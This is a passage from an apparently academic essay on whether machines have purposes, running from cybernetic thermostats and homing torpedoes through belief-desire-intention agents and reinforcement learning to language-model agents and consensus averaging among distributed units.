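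He then asks whether the heating comes on *because* it will restore the temperature. He summarises such systems with the formula

E + R = C

where E is the effect of the environment, R is the response and C is the constant result. If an open window would cool the room by three degrees, the heating warms it by three, and the sum is zero. Perry grants that the response varies with the disturbance so as to produce a constant result. But given the rule built into the mechanism, the disturbance alone determines the response. For the response to occur because of its result, the result would have to decide whether the response occurs.

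A thermostat wired backwards shows what Perry means. The temperature reading triggers the response, and the bad result does nothing to stop it. A correctly wired thermostat works the same way, except that its responses happen to help.

Perry thinks prediction by itself brings a system no closer to purpose, although the 1943 classification put predictive behaviour at the top. A migrating bird starts to fly south at the first cold of autumn, before winter has harmed it. Perry calls this preparatory adjustment and thinks it is as automatic as a cough, because the bird responds in the same way to a cue that recurs every year. He allows that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature good and an open window bad, but he prefers to keep the vocabulary of purpose for adjustment that can itself be modified.

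The homeostat, built three decades later, comes closer to meeting this requirement, because each of its settings lasts only if the result is good. If Perry was right about what purpose requires, feedback around a fixed rule is not enough, but a loop that changes the rule may be. However, his requirement concerns only how the result affects the response, so a machine could meet it completely and still work towards a condition that matters only to its owner.

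### The torpedo without a target

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1959. The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object or event. If a submarine fires a homing torpedo into an empty stretch of sea, there is no ship for the torpedo to be at a distance from, and no signal from one to correct its course. It is hard to say what the torpedo is seeking. By the definition, feedback from a goal does not control its behaviour, although the mechanism is the same as it would be with a ship nearby.

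Human purposes do not depend on their objects in this way. Someone can search the house for a letter that went out with the rubbish a week ago. The letter is gone and sends no signals, but it is clearly what the person is looking for.

Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. William Powers, who built a psychology on control theory, held a similar view. If a control system's goal is a certain input, the torpedo's goal is a certain sound signal, such as one that is equally strong on both sides and growing louder. The mechanism contains this goal whether or not there is a ship. In an empty sea, the torpedo circles without reaching it, just as a thermostat in a house with a broken boiler has a set point that the room never reaches.

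However, this answer makes it difficult to explain how the torpedo can go wrong. A warship can tow a noisemaker that produces the signal, and the torpedo may then blow up the noisemaker. If its goal was the signal, it succeeded. It missed only if it was supposed to hit the ship, which was the navy's goal. By contrast, someone who runs after a friend in the street and catches up with a stranger in the same coat has made a mistake, because the runner wanted to reach the friend and not just someone who looked like the friend. A critic can therefore press Taylor's complaint again. The goal found in the mechanism is not the one people usually mean when they call the torpedo purposeful.

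### Jonas on the torpedo and its pilot

The philosopher Hans Jonas published a broader criticism in the early 1950s. He left it to specialists to judge cybernetics as a science, but objected to the claim that its concepts apply to machines, animals and thought in exactly the same literal sense.

Jonas's argument starts with the words "final condition". If a goal is merely the condition in which a process ends, then every process that runs down has one, and a clock has the goal of stopping. Jonas is right that this is an end in the sense of a finish, not an aim. But Perry's distinction limits the objection, because a torpedo is controlled by its distance from the ship, while a clock that runs down is not controlled by its distance from standing still. The objection defeats the broad definition of purposeful behaviour but leaves the narrower one, behaviour under negative feedback, more or less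 intact.

Jonas then looks for the purpose inside the torpedo. The detector registers a sound, a circuit passes on a current and a motor turns the rudder. None of these parts has the purpose of sinking a ship. As Sachs (2022) reconstructs the argument in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas holds that if a human pilot steers, the purpose belongs to the pilot and not to the instrument. We would not attribute it to the pilot, the hull and the explosives together. If engineers then replace the pilot with a regulator, a mechanical part like the rest, they remove the only component that had a purpose and add one that has none. Jonas concludes that the torpedo as a whole cannot have gained a purpose of its own from the exchange, although it still serves one.

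In both Rosenblueth and Wiener's car and Jonas's torpedo, a device takes over from a person and the vehicle behaves as before. Rosenblueth and Wiener infer that the purpose remains because the behaviour has not changed, while Jonas infers that it is gone because the person is gone. The substitution alone supports neither conclusion. It shows only that watching the vehicle from outside cannot settle whether the purpose remains.

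Jonas's argument is weakest where it moves from the parts to the whole, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. No single part of Watt's engine regulates its speed, but the complete loop does. The example of the pilot shows that a whole does not acquire a purpose by containing someone who has one. It leaves open whether a whole can have a purpose because of the way its parts are connected. If that were impossible, people would have no purposes either, since no single nerve cell has one.

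Jonas would say that a person differs from a torpedo in having needs, and his critique depends mainly on this claim. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy from its surroundings. It is distinct from these surroundings yet depends on them, a condition Jonas calls "needful freedom". What happens to it therefore matters to it, and it acts because of what it needs or cares about. For Jonas, feedback is at best a necessary condition of such behaviour. A torpedo uses feedback, but it has no stake in reaching its target and is destroyed when it does.

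This argument is better than the one about the pilot, but Jonas's defence of it makes it hard to apply to new cases. He thinks we recognise need in other living things because we know it from our own bodies. An observer with no body who knew only the laws of physics would see matter passing through a region of space and miss the organism. If that is true, examining a machine's construction could never show that it has needs, and we have no first-hand experience of being a machine that could show it either.

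### Agency from self-maintenance

Later writers have tried to keep the link between need and purpose while stating it in terms biologists can investigate. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency. An agent must have individuality, which means that its own activity sets it apart from its surroundings. Its relation to those surroundings must be asymmetric, which means that the agent is a source of their interactions and does not merely undergo them. Its activity must also succeed or fail by norms that arise from the agent itself.

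A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a simple case of agency. It makes the membrane that separates it from the water, drives its own movement and changes direction according to what it senses. If it swims away from the sugar, something has gone wrong for the bacterium, because without food it will fall apart. A thermostat is a weaker case. Whether the boiler and the radiators are part of it depends on how an engineer draws the diagram. It influences the room as well as responding to it, so it may partly satisfy the condition of asymmetry. But if the room stays cold, the thermostat has failed only by the standard of the people who live there.

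The organisational approach in theoretical biology, which Sachs defends, describes more exactly how a norm could arise from a system. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as the walls of a pipe channel water and an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. In an organism, the processes that constraints channel also produce and repair constraints, so the whole set maintains itself. Biologists of this school call this closure. A heating system lacks closure because the heat that the thermostat channels does not make or repair the thermostat.

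Sachs agrees with Jonas that the circular causation of cybernetics cannot account for purposes in living things. But he thinks Jonas was wrong to rule out every kind of circular causation, because closure is also circular and explains why an organism has to act to go on existing. If Sachs is right, one can look for a system's needs in how it is organised without first knowing what it is like to be that system.

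In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set an even stricter standard for agency, calling it "too permissive" to attribute agency to anything that returns to a preferred state. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but their norms have different origins. People assign a thermostat its function, whereas a cell's processes contribute to the conditions they need to continue. Attributing agency to everything with a preferred state would obscure this difference.

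López-Díaz and Gershenson associate the permissive view with both Ashby and the 2009 proposal by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The criticism fits Ashby better, since the 2009 proposal also requires the norms to come from the agent. But López-Díaz and Gershenson usefully separate four conditions that writers on agency often run together. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter and energy flow through it. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain what keeps it viable. It is an agent only if it also adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, and this anticipation comes from its own organisation. It is open-ended if it can also rebuild the norms and variables that define what counts as staying viable.

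By these standards, even a thermostat that switches the heater off early is not an agent, because an engineer chose the timing and bad timing does not harm the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the conditions as defeasible and their list of experimental signs as provisional. Their paper is a theoretical proposal, so it shows how self-maintenance and anticipation could be used to distinguish agents from non-agents more than it shows that they must be.

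### How functionalists can answer

Functionalists hold that a purpose is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, regardless of what it is made of, and they can point to cruise control as an example. In *The Things We Do*, Cziko describes how a driver presses a button at, say, 65 miles an hour, and this speed becomes the system's goal or purpose. The driver may then forget about the speed, and the system will still open the throttle on a hill. To predict what the system will do, one must know the set speed but not what the driver is thinking. It also does not seem to matter that the goal came from somebody else, since a courier gets each address from a dispatcher and still has the purpose of reaching it.

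A defender of Jonas can reply that the courier took the job for reasons of his own, such as the wages, and that cruise control has no reasons for holding 65. But functionalists can also point out that nobody chooses to keep their body at about 37°. Evolution produced the mechanism, and each person inherits it with its target already set. If a target that comes from outside could never be a system's own, much of what animals do would not serve purposes of their own either. Perry's remark that design is accidental to the thermostat supports this argument.

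The best answer to this is that the two targets differ in what depends on them. A person whose body cools to 20° will probably die, but a thermostat in an unheated house is unharmed. This difference seems real, but relying on it means giving up what is probably the most common reason for denying that machines have purposes, which is that somebody else set their goals. The test becomes whether the system's own existence is at stake, and a machine could be built so that it is.

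A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low comes slightly closer to having a purpose of its own, because it must act to keep working. But if it fails, it only stops, and someone can recharge it a year later and find it as good as before, whereas a starved animal would have decayed by then. Charging also does not renew the robot's motors and wheels. It would be much harder to deny intrinsic purpose to a machine that continually rebuilt its own parts, and López-Díaz and Gershenson do not claim that intrinsic purpose by itself separates every organism from every possible machine.

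A more radical reply is to question whether purposes require needs. A being that never had to eat and that nothing could damage might still plan a garden, change the plan when frost killed the seedlings, and explain why it gave up on roses. Most people would probably say that it had purposes, and Taylor would agree if it had desires and beliefs. Jonas would have to deny it, but López-Díaz and Gershenson would not have to, because they present their account as one biological route to agency. The example suggests that self-maintenance may not be the only way to have purposes of one's own.

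The imaginary gardener gives little reason to think that a thermostat has purposes of its own, though. The gardener seems to have purposes because it chooses its goals and gives one up when it finds a reason to. A controller with a fixed set point can do neither. Unlike a hammer or a clock, it has a goal that an experimenter can discover and that explains its behaviour, but neither the functionalist's gardener nor Jonas's organism gives any reason to call that goal the controller's own.

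## How self-activating programs start actions without a command

A gardener sets a lawn sprinkler's timer to six in the morning and goes on holiday. Every day at six, the timer opens the valve, then closes it twenty minutes later. Nobody gives a command on those mornings, so in one sense the sprinkler starts itself. It has no sensors, so it waters the lawn even when it is raining.

The sprinkler is a difficult case for a scale that ranks self-activating machines above machines with feedback, because it activates itself but has no feedback. If starting without a command were enough to make a machine proactive, the sprinkler would rank above a heating system that adapts to the weather, which few people would accept.

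"Self-activating" can mean three different things:

- The machine is self-starting. A trigger inside it, such as a clock or a computed value, replaces the command.
- The machine sets its own subgoals. Someone gives it a goal, and it works out what it has to achieve on the way.
- The machine changes its own rules. After some experience, it responds differently to the same situation.

A machine can do one of these without the others. The sprinkler only starts itself. A navigation system works out a route turn by turn, but only after the driver enters a destination. Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings but never worked out a subgoal. Rammert uses more than one of these meanings. He includes both a train brake that starts itself and software agents that change their programs through case-based learning, which means storing earlier cases and reusing what worked in similar ones.

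It can be unclear whether a machine starts itself. A gardener who sets a sprinkler to run at six every morning has arguably given a command that covers every morning in advance. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Wyrde AI, takes this view and counts schedules as external activation, along with requests, events and tool results. The answer also depends on where one draws the machine's boundary. The trigger is internal if the clock is in the sprinkler's housing but external if the gardener's phone sends the signal, even though the lawn gets the same water at the same time.

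### A car that brakes itself on a bend

Rammert's own example of a proactive system, car stabilisation (which engineers call electronic stability control), is a better test because it does have sensors. It compares how fast the car is turning with how fast the driver is trying to turn it, and brakes a single wheel if the two differ too much.

The computer has to estimate what the driver wants from the steering. A standard formula is

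intended turning rate = vδ/(L + Kv²)

where v is the car's speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L the distance between the front and rear axles. K is a constant for the particular car. The term Kv² is there because most cars follow their front wheels less closely the faster they go.

Suppose the car enters a left-hand bend at 25 metres a second, or 90 km/h, with its front wheels at 0.04 radians, a little over two degrees. If L is 2.7 m and K is 0.003 s²/m, the intended rate is

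25 × 0.04/(2.7 + 0.003 × 625) = 1/4.575 = 0.219 radians a second

or about 12.5° a second. A sensor measures that the car is actually turning at 20° a second, because its rear tyres have begun to slide outwards. The difference is 7.5°. Small differences occur all the time in ordinary driving, so engineers set a threshold below which the system does nothing. If the threshold is 4°, the computer now brakes the front right wheel.

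This pulls the right side of the car back and turns its nose away from the inside of the bend. A braking force of 2,000 newtons acting 0.75 m to the right of the car's centre produces a torque of 1,500 newton metres. If the car's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned, is 2,500 kg m², the torque slows the rotation by 0.6 radians per second, or about 34° per second, every second. That would remove the extra 7.5° per second in roughly a fifth of a second, although a real car's tyres add other forces. The computer keeps measuring and releases the brake as the difference shrinks. If the car had been turning too slowly, the system would have braked the inside rear wheel to pull the car into the bend.

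The driver has not touched the brake pedal and may not know the car was sliding, but still sets the target by steering. If the front wheels had been at 0.064 radians, the intended rate would have been 20°, and the same sensor reading would not have triggered braking.

This target also depends heavily on the engineers' choices. If they had left out the term Kv², the formula would have given an intended rate of about 21° a second, and the system would have done nothing while the car spun. They also have to allow for the road. If wet tyres can hold the car only up to a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car can turn at no more than 4/25 = 0.16 radians (about 9°) a second at this speed. A well-designed system therefore lowers its target to 9° a second, which is less than the driver is steering for.

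### Why a thermostat starts itself too

Stability control is a negative feedback loop that acts without a command from the driver. A thermostat also acts without a command. Someone sets it to 20° in October, and it turns on the heating at three o'clock on a January night while everyone in the house is asleep. Acting without a command is therefore not enough to put stability control above an ordinary reactive system. If it were enough to make a system proactive, the thermostat would be proactive too, and could no longer serve as one of the most familiar examples of the reactive level.

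The way the two devices get their targets does not seem to make them different kinds of machine. The thermostat's target stays where somebody set it, while the stability system computes a new one many times a second. But a heating system that lowers its own target at night also computes it, and this seems like an improvement to a reactive machine rather than a new kind of activity. Selecting among outputs does not clearly separate the devices either. The stability system selects one of four wheels, while the thermostat has only one boiler to switch on, but a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling also has to select, and adding more outputs would not obviously make it proactive.

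People probably call stability control proactive because it intervenes in something a person is doing. The driver is steering, and the car adds a different kind of action that the driver did not expect. This matters for Rammert's project on how people and machines jointly produce an action. But the intervention is a feature of the machine's relation to its user, and the same control loop in an unmanned vehicle would not surprise anyone.

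An ordinary stability system is not "self-activating" in either of the other two senses. A fixed rule determines which wheel to brake, and the system responds to the thousandth skid just as it did to the first. So if the proactive level is to contain more than feedback loops that switch themselves on, something other than self-starting has to define it. Rammert's second example, the help agent, is more promising. To offer useful help unasked, a program has to connect what the user is doing with what the user may be trying to achieve.

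### Initiative in the definitions of the 1990s

When software agents became popular, computer scientists tried to define them. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, list four properties of an agent in what they call the weak sense. Autonomy means that the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through a communication language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. Pro-activeness means that it can take the initiative to pursue goals, as well as respond to its environment.

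Rammert cites this list when he explains what agents are, but stability control would probably fail the list's test of pro-activeness. The system acts only when the car's movement differs from the steering.

Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate initiative with a digital assistant that detects an email accepting its user's paper for a conference. Without prompting, the assistant searches databases for travel arrangements, then presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The email is a stimulus, but the assistant takes the initiative in the sense that it connects the news with a goal that the email doesn't mention.

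In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about a dozen definitions of an agent and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. It acts to further its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

A payroll program fails this definition on two counts. The salaries it pays do not normally affect the data it reads next time, and it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. In discussing a looser definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser ask whether it would matter if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. Under their own definition it would matter very little, because the salaries would still not affect the program's later input. The same is true of the sprinkler, which senses nothing. If the gardener adds a probe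 that measures soil moisture, the water changes the next reading, and the sprinkler comes much closer to being an agent. Franklin and Graesser similarly say that a spell checker the writer runs at the end is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be.

A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, and they accept this as an oddity at the definition's extremes. But it causes a problem in their classification. They list "goal-oriented" as a property that every agent has by definition, also call it "pro-active", and explain it as not simply acting in response to the environment, yet a thermostat seems only to respond to its environment. Their phrase "its own agenda" doesn't solve the problem, because they explicitly include goals that somebody else designed into the system.

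### An assistant that books a trip

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of agency, in which people design or describe a system in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention model, in which these states are data stored in the program. Beliefs are what the program has recorded about the world, desires are goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing.

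The conference trip shows how the cycle works. Suppose the user is a researcher in Leeds who has told the program that she likes to present her papers in person and doesn't want to spend much on travel.

1. The program updates its beliefs. It reads the email and records that she has a talk in Lisbon on Tuesday at nine. Her calendar adds that she teaches on Monday until two.
2. It generates options. The new belief makes the goal of presenting in person relevant, and there are two ways for her to give the talk: she can fly to Lisbon or speak by video.
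3. It selects one option and commits to it. The intention is now that she will be in Lisbon by Monday night.
4. It makes a plan. To fulfil the intention she needs a flight on Monday afternoon and a hotel room. These are subgoals that nobody entered.
5. It carries out the first step and searches for a direct flight.
6. It checks the result. The flight is full, so the program corrects its belief that there were seats. It keeps the intention but drops the plan, returns to step 4 and finds a connection through Madrid.

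If another email arrives to say that the organisers have cancelled the conference, the program should drop the intention as well.

The model's idea of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For Bratman, an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles a question. Once the program has committed to the trip, it no longer compares flying with a video call and can use its time to look at flights. It can also rely on the commitment when making other plans, for example by declining a dinner invitation in Leeds on Monday evening.

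The drawback is that a program which never reconsiders its intentions will book the only remaining connection even if it is very expensive. A program that reconsiders after every step, however, may still be weighing up the video call when the last seat is sold. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning, a method by which systems learn from rewards, to criticise Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it moves reasoning from ends to means. One might doubt both claims because the researcher learns what going to Lisbon involves, including the price of the flight, only by planning the trip, and the price may be a good reason not to go. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in slides for a 2011 conference, likewise describes decisions as moving both from ends to means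 and from means to further ends.

The cycle explains self-starting better than the sprinkler's timer does. The program runs the cycle's first steps all the time, and most new beliefs don't make any stored goal relevant. When a new belief does, the program starts searching for flights. But a stored goal doesn't by itself determine the right moment to act. Ferreira points out that a standing intention can lie dormant, and that a system may have reason to defer, suppress or revise it.

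Describing the travel program in terms of beliefs and intentions is more than a way of speaking, because its behaviour is much easier to predict from its goals than from its code, and its beliefs and intentions are separate structures that a programmer can inspect. This does not show that the program wants to go to Lisbon. The same vocabulary adds nothing to a description of a light switch. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's observation that one can coherently describe a switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. That description is useless because we already understand the switch in simpler terms.

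### Whose goals the assistant pursues

The assistant can choose between a flight through Madrid and a direct one, but the researcher decides the purpose of the trip. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, calls control over the means "executive" autonomy and contrasts it with "motivational" autonomy, which a system has only if it has goals of its own. He regards only motivational autonomy as full autonomy. He also thinks autonomy is always relative, so a system may be independent of a person for one task and dependent on the same person for another. For example, the assistant can find a flight without the researcher's help but may need her approval to pay for it.

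Other definitions require autonomy only over means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, defines "functional agency" by three conditions. A system must generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when this relation changes so that it continues to do well. It does not have to choose the objective. A thermostat fails this definition because engineers built the relation between heating and temperature into its design and its rule never changes. Franklin and Graesser's definition, which also leaves the choice of goals to somebody else, includes thermostats.

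The obvious objection to calling any program fully autonomous is that all its goals are delegated. A program looks for a seat because its user has to get to Lisbon, and she has to get there because she likes to present in person, as she told the program. If the program had acquired that goal some other way, it would have done so through a procedure that a programmer wrote. Any subgoals it sets are delegated too, because they matter only for the sake of the goal above them.

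This objection is right about the travel program, but applied generally it would exclude too much. Castelfranchi's list of the sources of goals groups those that evolution gave an animal with those that an engineer designed into a machine. A test that ruled out every goal a system had not chosen would also rule out many of people's own, like the inherited target for body temperature.

People also take on each other's goals without becoming mere instruments. In what Castelfranchi calls goal adoption, someone comes to have a goal because she believes that another person has it. She may adopt it out of kindness, because the two depend on each other for a common result, or for her own profit, like Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. Even when someone adopts a goal because of an order, she has a motive for obeying and could refuse. *Founding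 Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats autonomy in delegation as one of several kinds of autonomy, and says that working within an organisation can increase an agent's autonomy as well as reduce it.

The travel program does not fall short just because its goal came from somebody else. But unlike the courier who works for wages, it has no other goals to weigh against the request. A programmer could make it more like the courier by giving it other goals and letting it refuse requests that conflict with them.

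### Goals that come from learning

Another reply to the objection is that a system can acquire goals by learning. The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a version of this reply for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns to maximize its total reward over a series of actions.

Suppose that a cleaning robot can either clean up some crumbs where it stands, which earns 2 points and ends the run, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a large spill worth 10 points. The robot stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. After an action, a common method called Q-learning shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

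R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received and Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the robot corrects each error completely.

The first time the robot opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for opening the door stays at 0. It then cleans the spill, the error is 10, and the estimate for cleaning spills rises to 10. The second time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. From then on, its estimate is 9 for opening the door and at most 2 for cleaning up the crumbs, although opening the door has never earned it a point and no programmer specified that doors were worth opening.

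Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this kind of history makes something an agent. An agent must produce some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning. The learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to improve the results of a whole series of actions. On this account, a thermostat is not an agent because it has learned nothing. An image classifier has learned, but its answers don't affect which pictures it receives next, so it cannot do one thing to make another possible. A robot that follows an efficient route through a maze is not an agent if a programmer worked out the route. Nor is a planning program that searches for the best course of action in a model its programmer supplied, so the travel assistant is not an agent unless it has learned.

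On Butlin's account, if engineers stop the cleaning robot from learning and send it out to work, it remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. If they then train a second robot to copy the first one's choices, the copy is not an agent, even if the two behave identically. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who looked only at behaviour, could not have drawn this distinction. Butlin draws it because he thinks that goals, like the functions of bodily organs, depend on how something came to be the way it is. The heart has the function of pumping because natural selection favoured it for pumping. He also doubts that looking only at what happens in the moment of action would work better, because a trained game-playing program may do no more reasoning about its next move than an image classifier does about its next label. It is not clear that the analogy with the heart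 should persuade someone who finds it hard to believe that two robots that behave identically could differ in agency.

Butlin's account partly answers the objection about delegated goals. The robot learned the value of opening doors without relying on a programmer's knowledge of the building, but an engineer decided that cleaning spills earns points. If the engineer reduces this reward to zero and lets the robot go on learning, the value it assigns to cleaning spills falls to zero, and then so does the value it assigns to opening the door. The robot never comes to value opening doors for its own sake. People sometimes do come to value a means for its own sake, as when a child who takes up the piano to please her parents goes on playing for years after they have stopped caring. Castelfranchi counts this change from means to end as one of the ways people acquire new goals. Learning can therefore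 give a machine subgoals that nobody chose, but someone else still sets the standard by which it learns. Butlin says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some of these systems, those that use a model of their environment to search ahead, can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. A robot of this kind would have learned what lies behind each door, and it would open one because its model predicts a spill there. It would plan, as the travel program does, but unlike that program it would also learn.

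### Language-model agents in 2026

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that calls the model repeatedly, stores notes between calls, and carries out the model's instructions to use tools such as a web browser or a calendar. Many of the agents in use in 2026 can arrange the whole conference trip, even if no programmer specified what to do when a flight is full.

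The weakest reason to call agents self-activating is that they start themselves. A user may set an agent to read her email every half hour, but a timer starts it, just as a timer starts a sprinkler. Ferreira writes that most current systems still wait for an outside trigger, though they may then carry out long and sophisticated tasks. What an agent does after the timer goes off can be more interesting, because it may find that nothing needs doing. Ferreira calls the question of whether, when and how to act the "activation problem". His example is an assistant that registers three things at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a series of messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. Normally the warning should come first, but the messages should come first if they say that an ambulance is taking the user's child to hospital. The assistant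 has to interrupt, wait or keep quiet depending on what matters to the user, which no timer or fixed threshold can determine. Ferreira proposes a theory of how a system might do this but reports no experiments.

The agents have a much stronger claim to setting their own subgoals. If a user asks for a trip to Lisbon, an agent may find that her passport is about to expire and look up how to renew it, although she never mentioned passports. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose view the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* contrast with Butlin's, propose a test that separates such an agent from the sprinkler. They deny that something has mental states if each of its movements is explained by another being's beliefs and desires about that movement, as a marionette's movements are explained by the puppeteer's. The sprinkler fails this test because the gardener intended every watering,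 while the agent passes because no designer had any beliefs about this user's passport. Passing removes one reason to deny that the agent has mental states, but it doesn't show that the agent has them.

The best-known measure of how long such an agent can work without help is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours. The model's own running time may be much longer or shorter than that. Most of the tasks are software problems with a clear test of success, and METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The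 time horizon is good evidence of whether a system can find its way through a long series of subgoals, but because METR gives the model every task, it does not measure whether the system would have started by itself.

The hardest question is whether these agents change their own rules. The internal parameters of the model at the centre usually stay the same while it works, but earlier parts of a session affect its later answers. Miehling and colleagues call this adaptation contextual. An agent with a memory can also write itself a note after a failed booking, such as "check the passport first", which the software will include in later calls to the model. The agent then handles the next trip differently, so the system has changed one of its rules even though the model has not changed.

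In 2022 Butlin held that a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because in training its outputs never affect its later inputs. According to the slides, in a 2024 paper he is more willing to attribute agency to systems built on such models. He counts the characters in a simulated town as agents because they draw conclusions from stored memories, and he is more confident about programs designed to evaluate their own failures and try again. But he doubts that the characters have desires, since their designers fixed their goals and reflection changes only their memories. Castelfranchi's distinction between means and ends applies here. An agent planning a trip can revise its notes about passports, but it can't evaluate whether the trip is worth making unless someone has given it that question too.

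There is also some doubt about what activates itself. The clock, the notes and the permission to spend money lie outside the language model, and a developer can remove any of them without changing the model. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to the long-standing assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual system. A claim that a language model books trips on its own initiative is incomplete unless it includes the scheduler that starts the model and the user who left it running.

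## How distributed systems coordinate themselves

The machines on the highest level of Rammert's scale are "distributed and self-coordinating systems". "Distributed", "self-coordinating" and "decentralised" refer to different features, although writers on robots and software often treat them as synonyms. A system is distributed if several units do its work. It is decentralised if no unit directs the others. It is self-coordinating if the units fit their actions together through local exchange, so that the division of work among them depends on that exchange.

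### Three systems with many units

On a simple bottling line, one machine fills the bottles, the next caps them and the last labels them. Each machine starts when a bottle reaches it, so the line is distributed and needs no controller. But the engineer who put the machines in this order decided in advance what each would do. If the capping machine breaks down, the other two don't take over its work, and the labelling machine goes on labelling open bottles.

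A warehouse with a central dispatcher copes better when a robot breaks down. The dispatcher is a computer that keeps track of all the robots and sends each one its next job and route, and if one stops, it gives that robot's job to another. The system is distributed but not decentralised, so the whole fleet stops if the dispatcher fails. The robots don't coordinate themselves, because each could carry out its orders without any information about the others.

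In a swarm, every robot runs the same program and responds to the robots near it. If one breaks down, its neighbours change how they move, without depending on any particular robot for instructions.

| System | Distributed | Decentralised | Self-coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robots with a dispatcher | Yes | No | No |
| Swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single system can also mix these arrangements. A dispatcher might assign jobs while robots that meet in an aisle work out between themselves which goes first.

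A system does not coordinate itself merely because its units communicate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the "strategic direction of agent activities". Rammert's example of brakes that communicate across the wheels is therefore not necessarily a case of self-coordination. In a car with stability control, sensors at the wheels send signals to a computer, which alone chooses which wheel to brake. The brakes would coordinate themselves only if the units at the wheels made that choice together. Similarly, the smart home in Rammert's other example does not coordinate itself if a single hub controls the lights, blinds and heating.

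### Agreeing on an average

Suppose three thermometers hang in a row along a greenhouse and read 18°, 20° and 25°. The heating should respond to their average, 21°, but each thermometer can exchange numbers only with the one next to it, so the two at the ends have no direct contact. They can still find the average if each keeps an estimate, which starts as its own reading, and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' estimates:

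x_i ← x_i + ε·Σ(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is the estimate of unit i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε determines how far an estimate moves at each step. With ε = 0.3, the first step gives

18 + 0.3 × (20 − 18) = 18.6

20 + 0.3 × [(18 − 20) + (25 − 20)] = 20.9

25 + 0.3 × (20 − 25) = 23.5

| Step | First | Middle | Last | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 25 | 63 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 23.5 | 63 |
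| 2 | 19.29 | 20.99 | 22.72 | 63 |
| 3 | 19.80 | 21.00 | 22.20 | 63 |
| 10 | 20.90 | 21.00 | 21.10 | 63 |

Engineers call this method consensus averaging. The sum stays at 63 because whatever one estimate gains from a neighbour, the neighbour loses. If the estimates become equal, each must therefore be 63/3 = 21. The gap between the two ends shrinks by 30% at every step, from 7 to 4.9 to 3.43.

The method works only if a chain of exchanges links every unit to every other and ε is not too large. Without such a chain, separate groups would settle on separate averages. In a 2007 survey of consensus methods, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray give a safe limit for ε of 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any unit has. The middle thermometer has two, so any ε below 0.5 is safe, although the exact limit for this row is 2/3. With ε = 1, the middle estimate would go from 20 to 23, then 17, then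 29. The same overcorrection makes a heating controller with too much gain unstable, except that here the correction comes from the neighbours.

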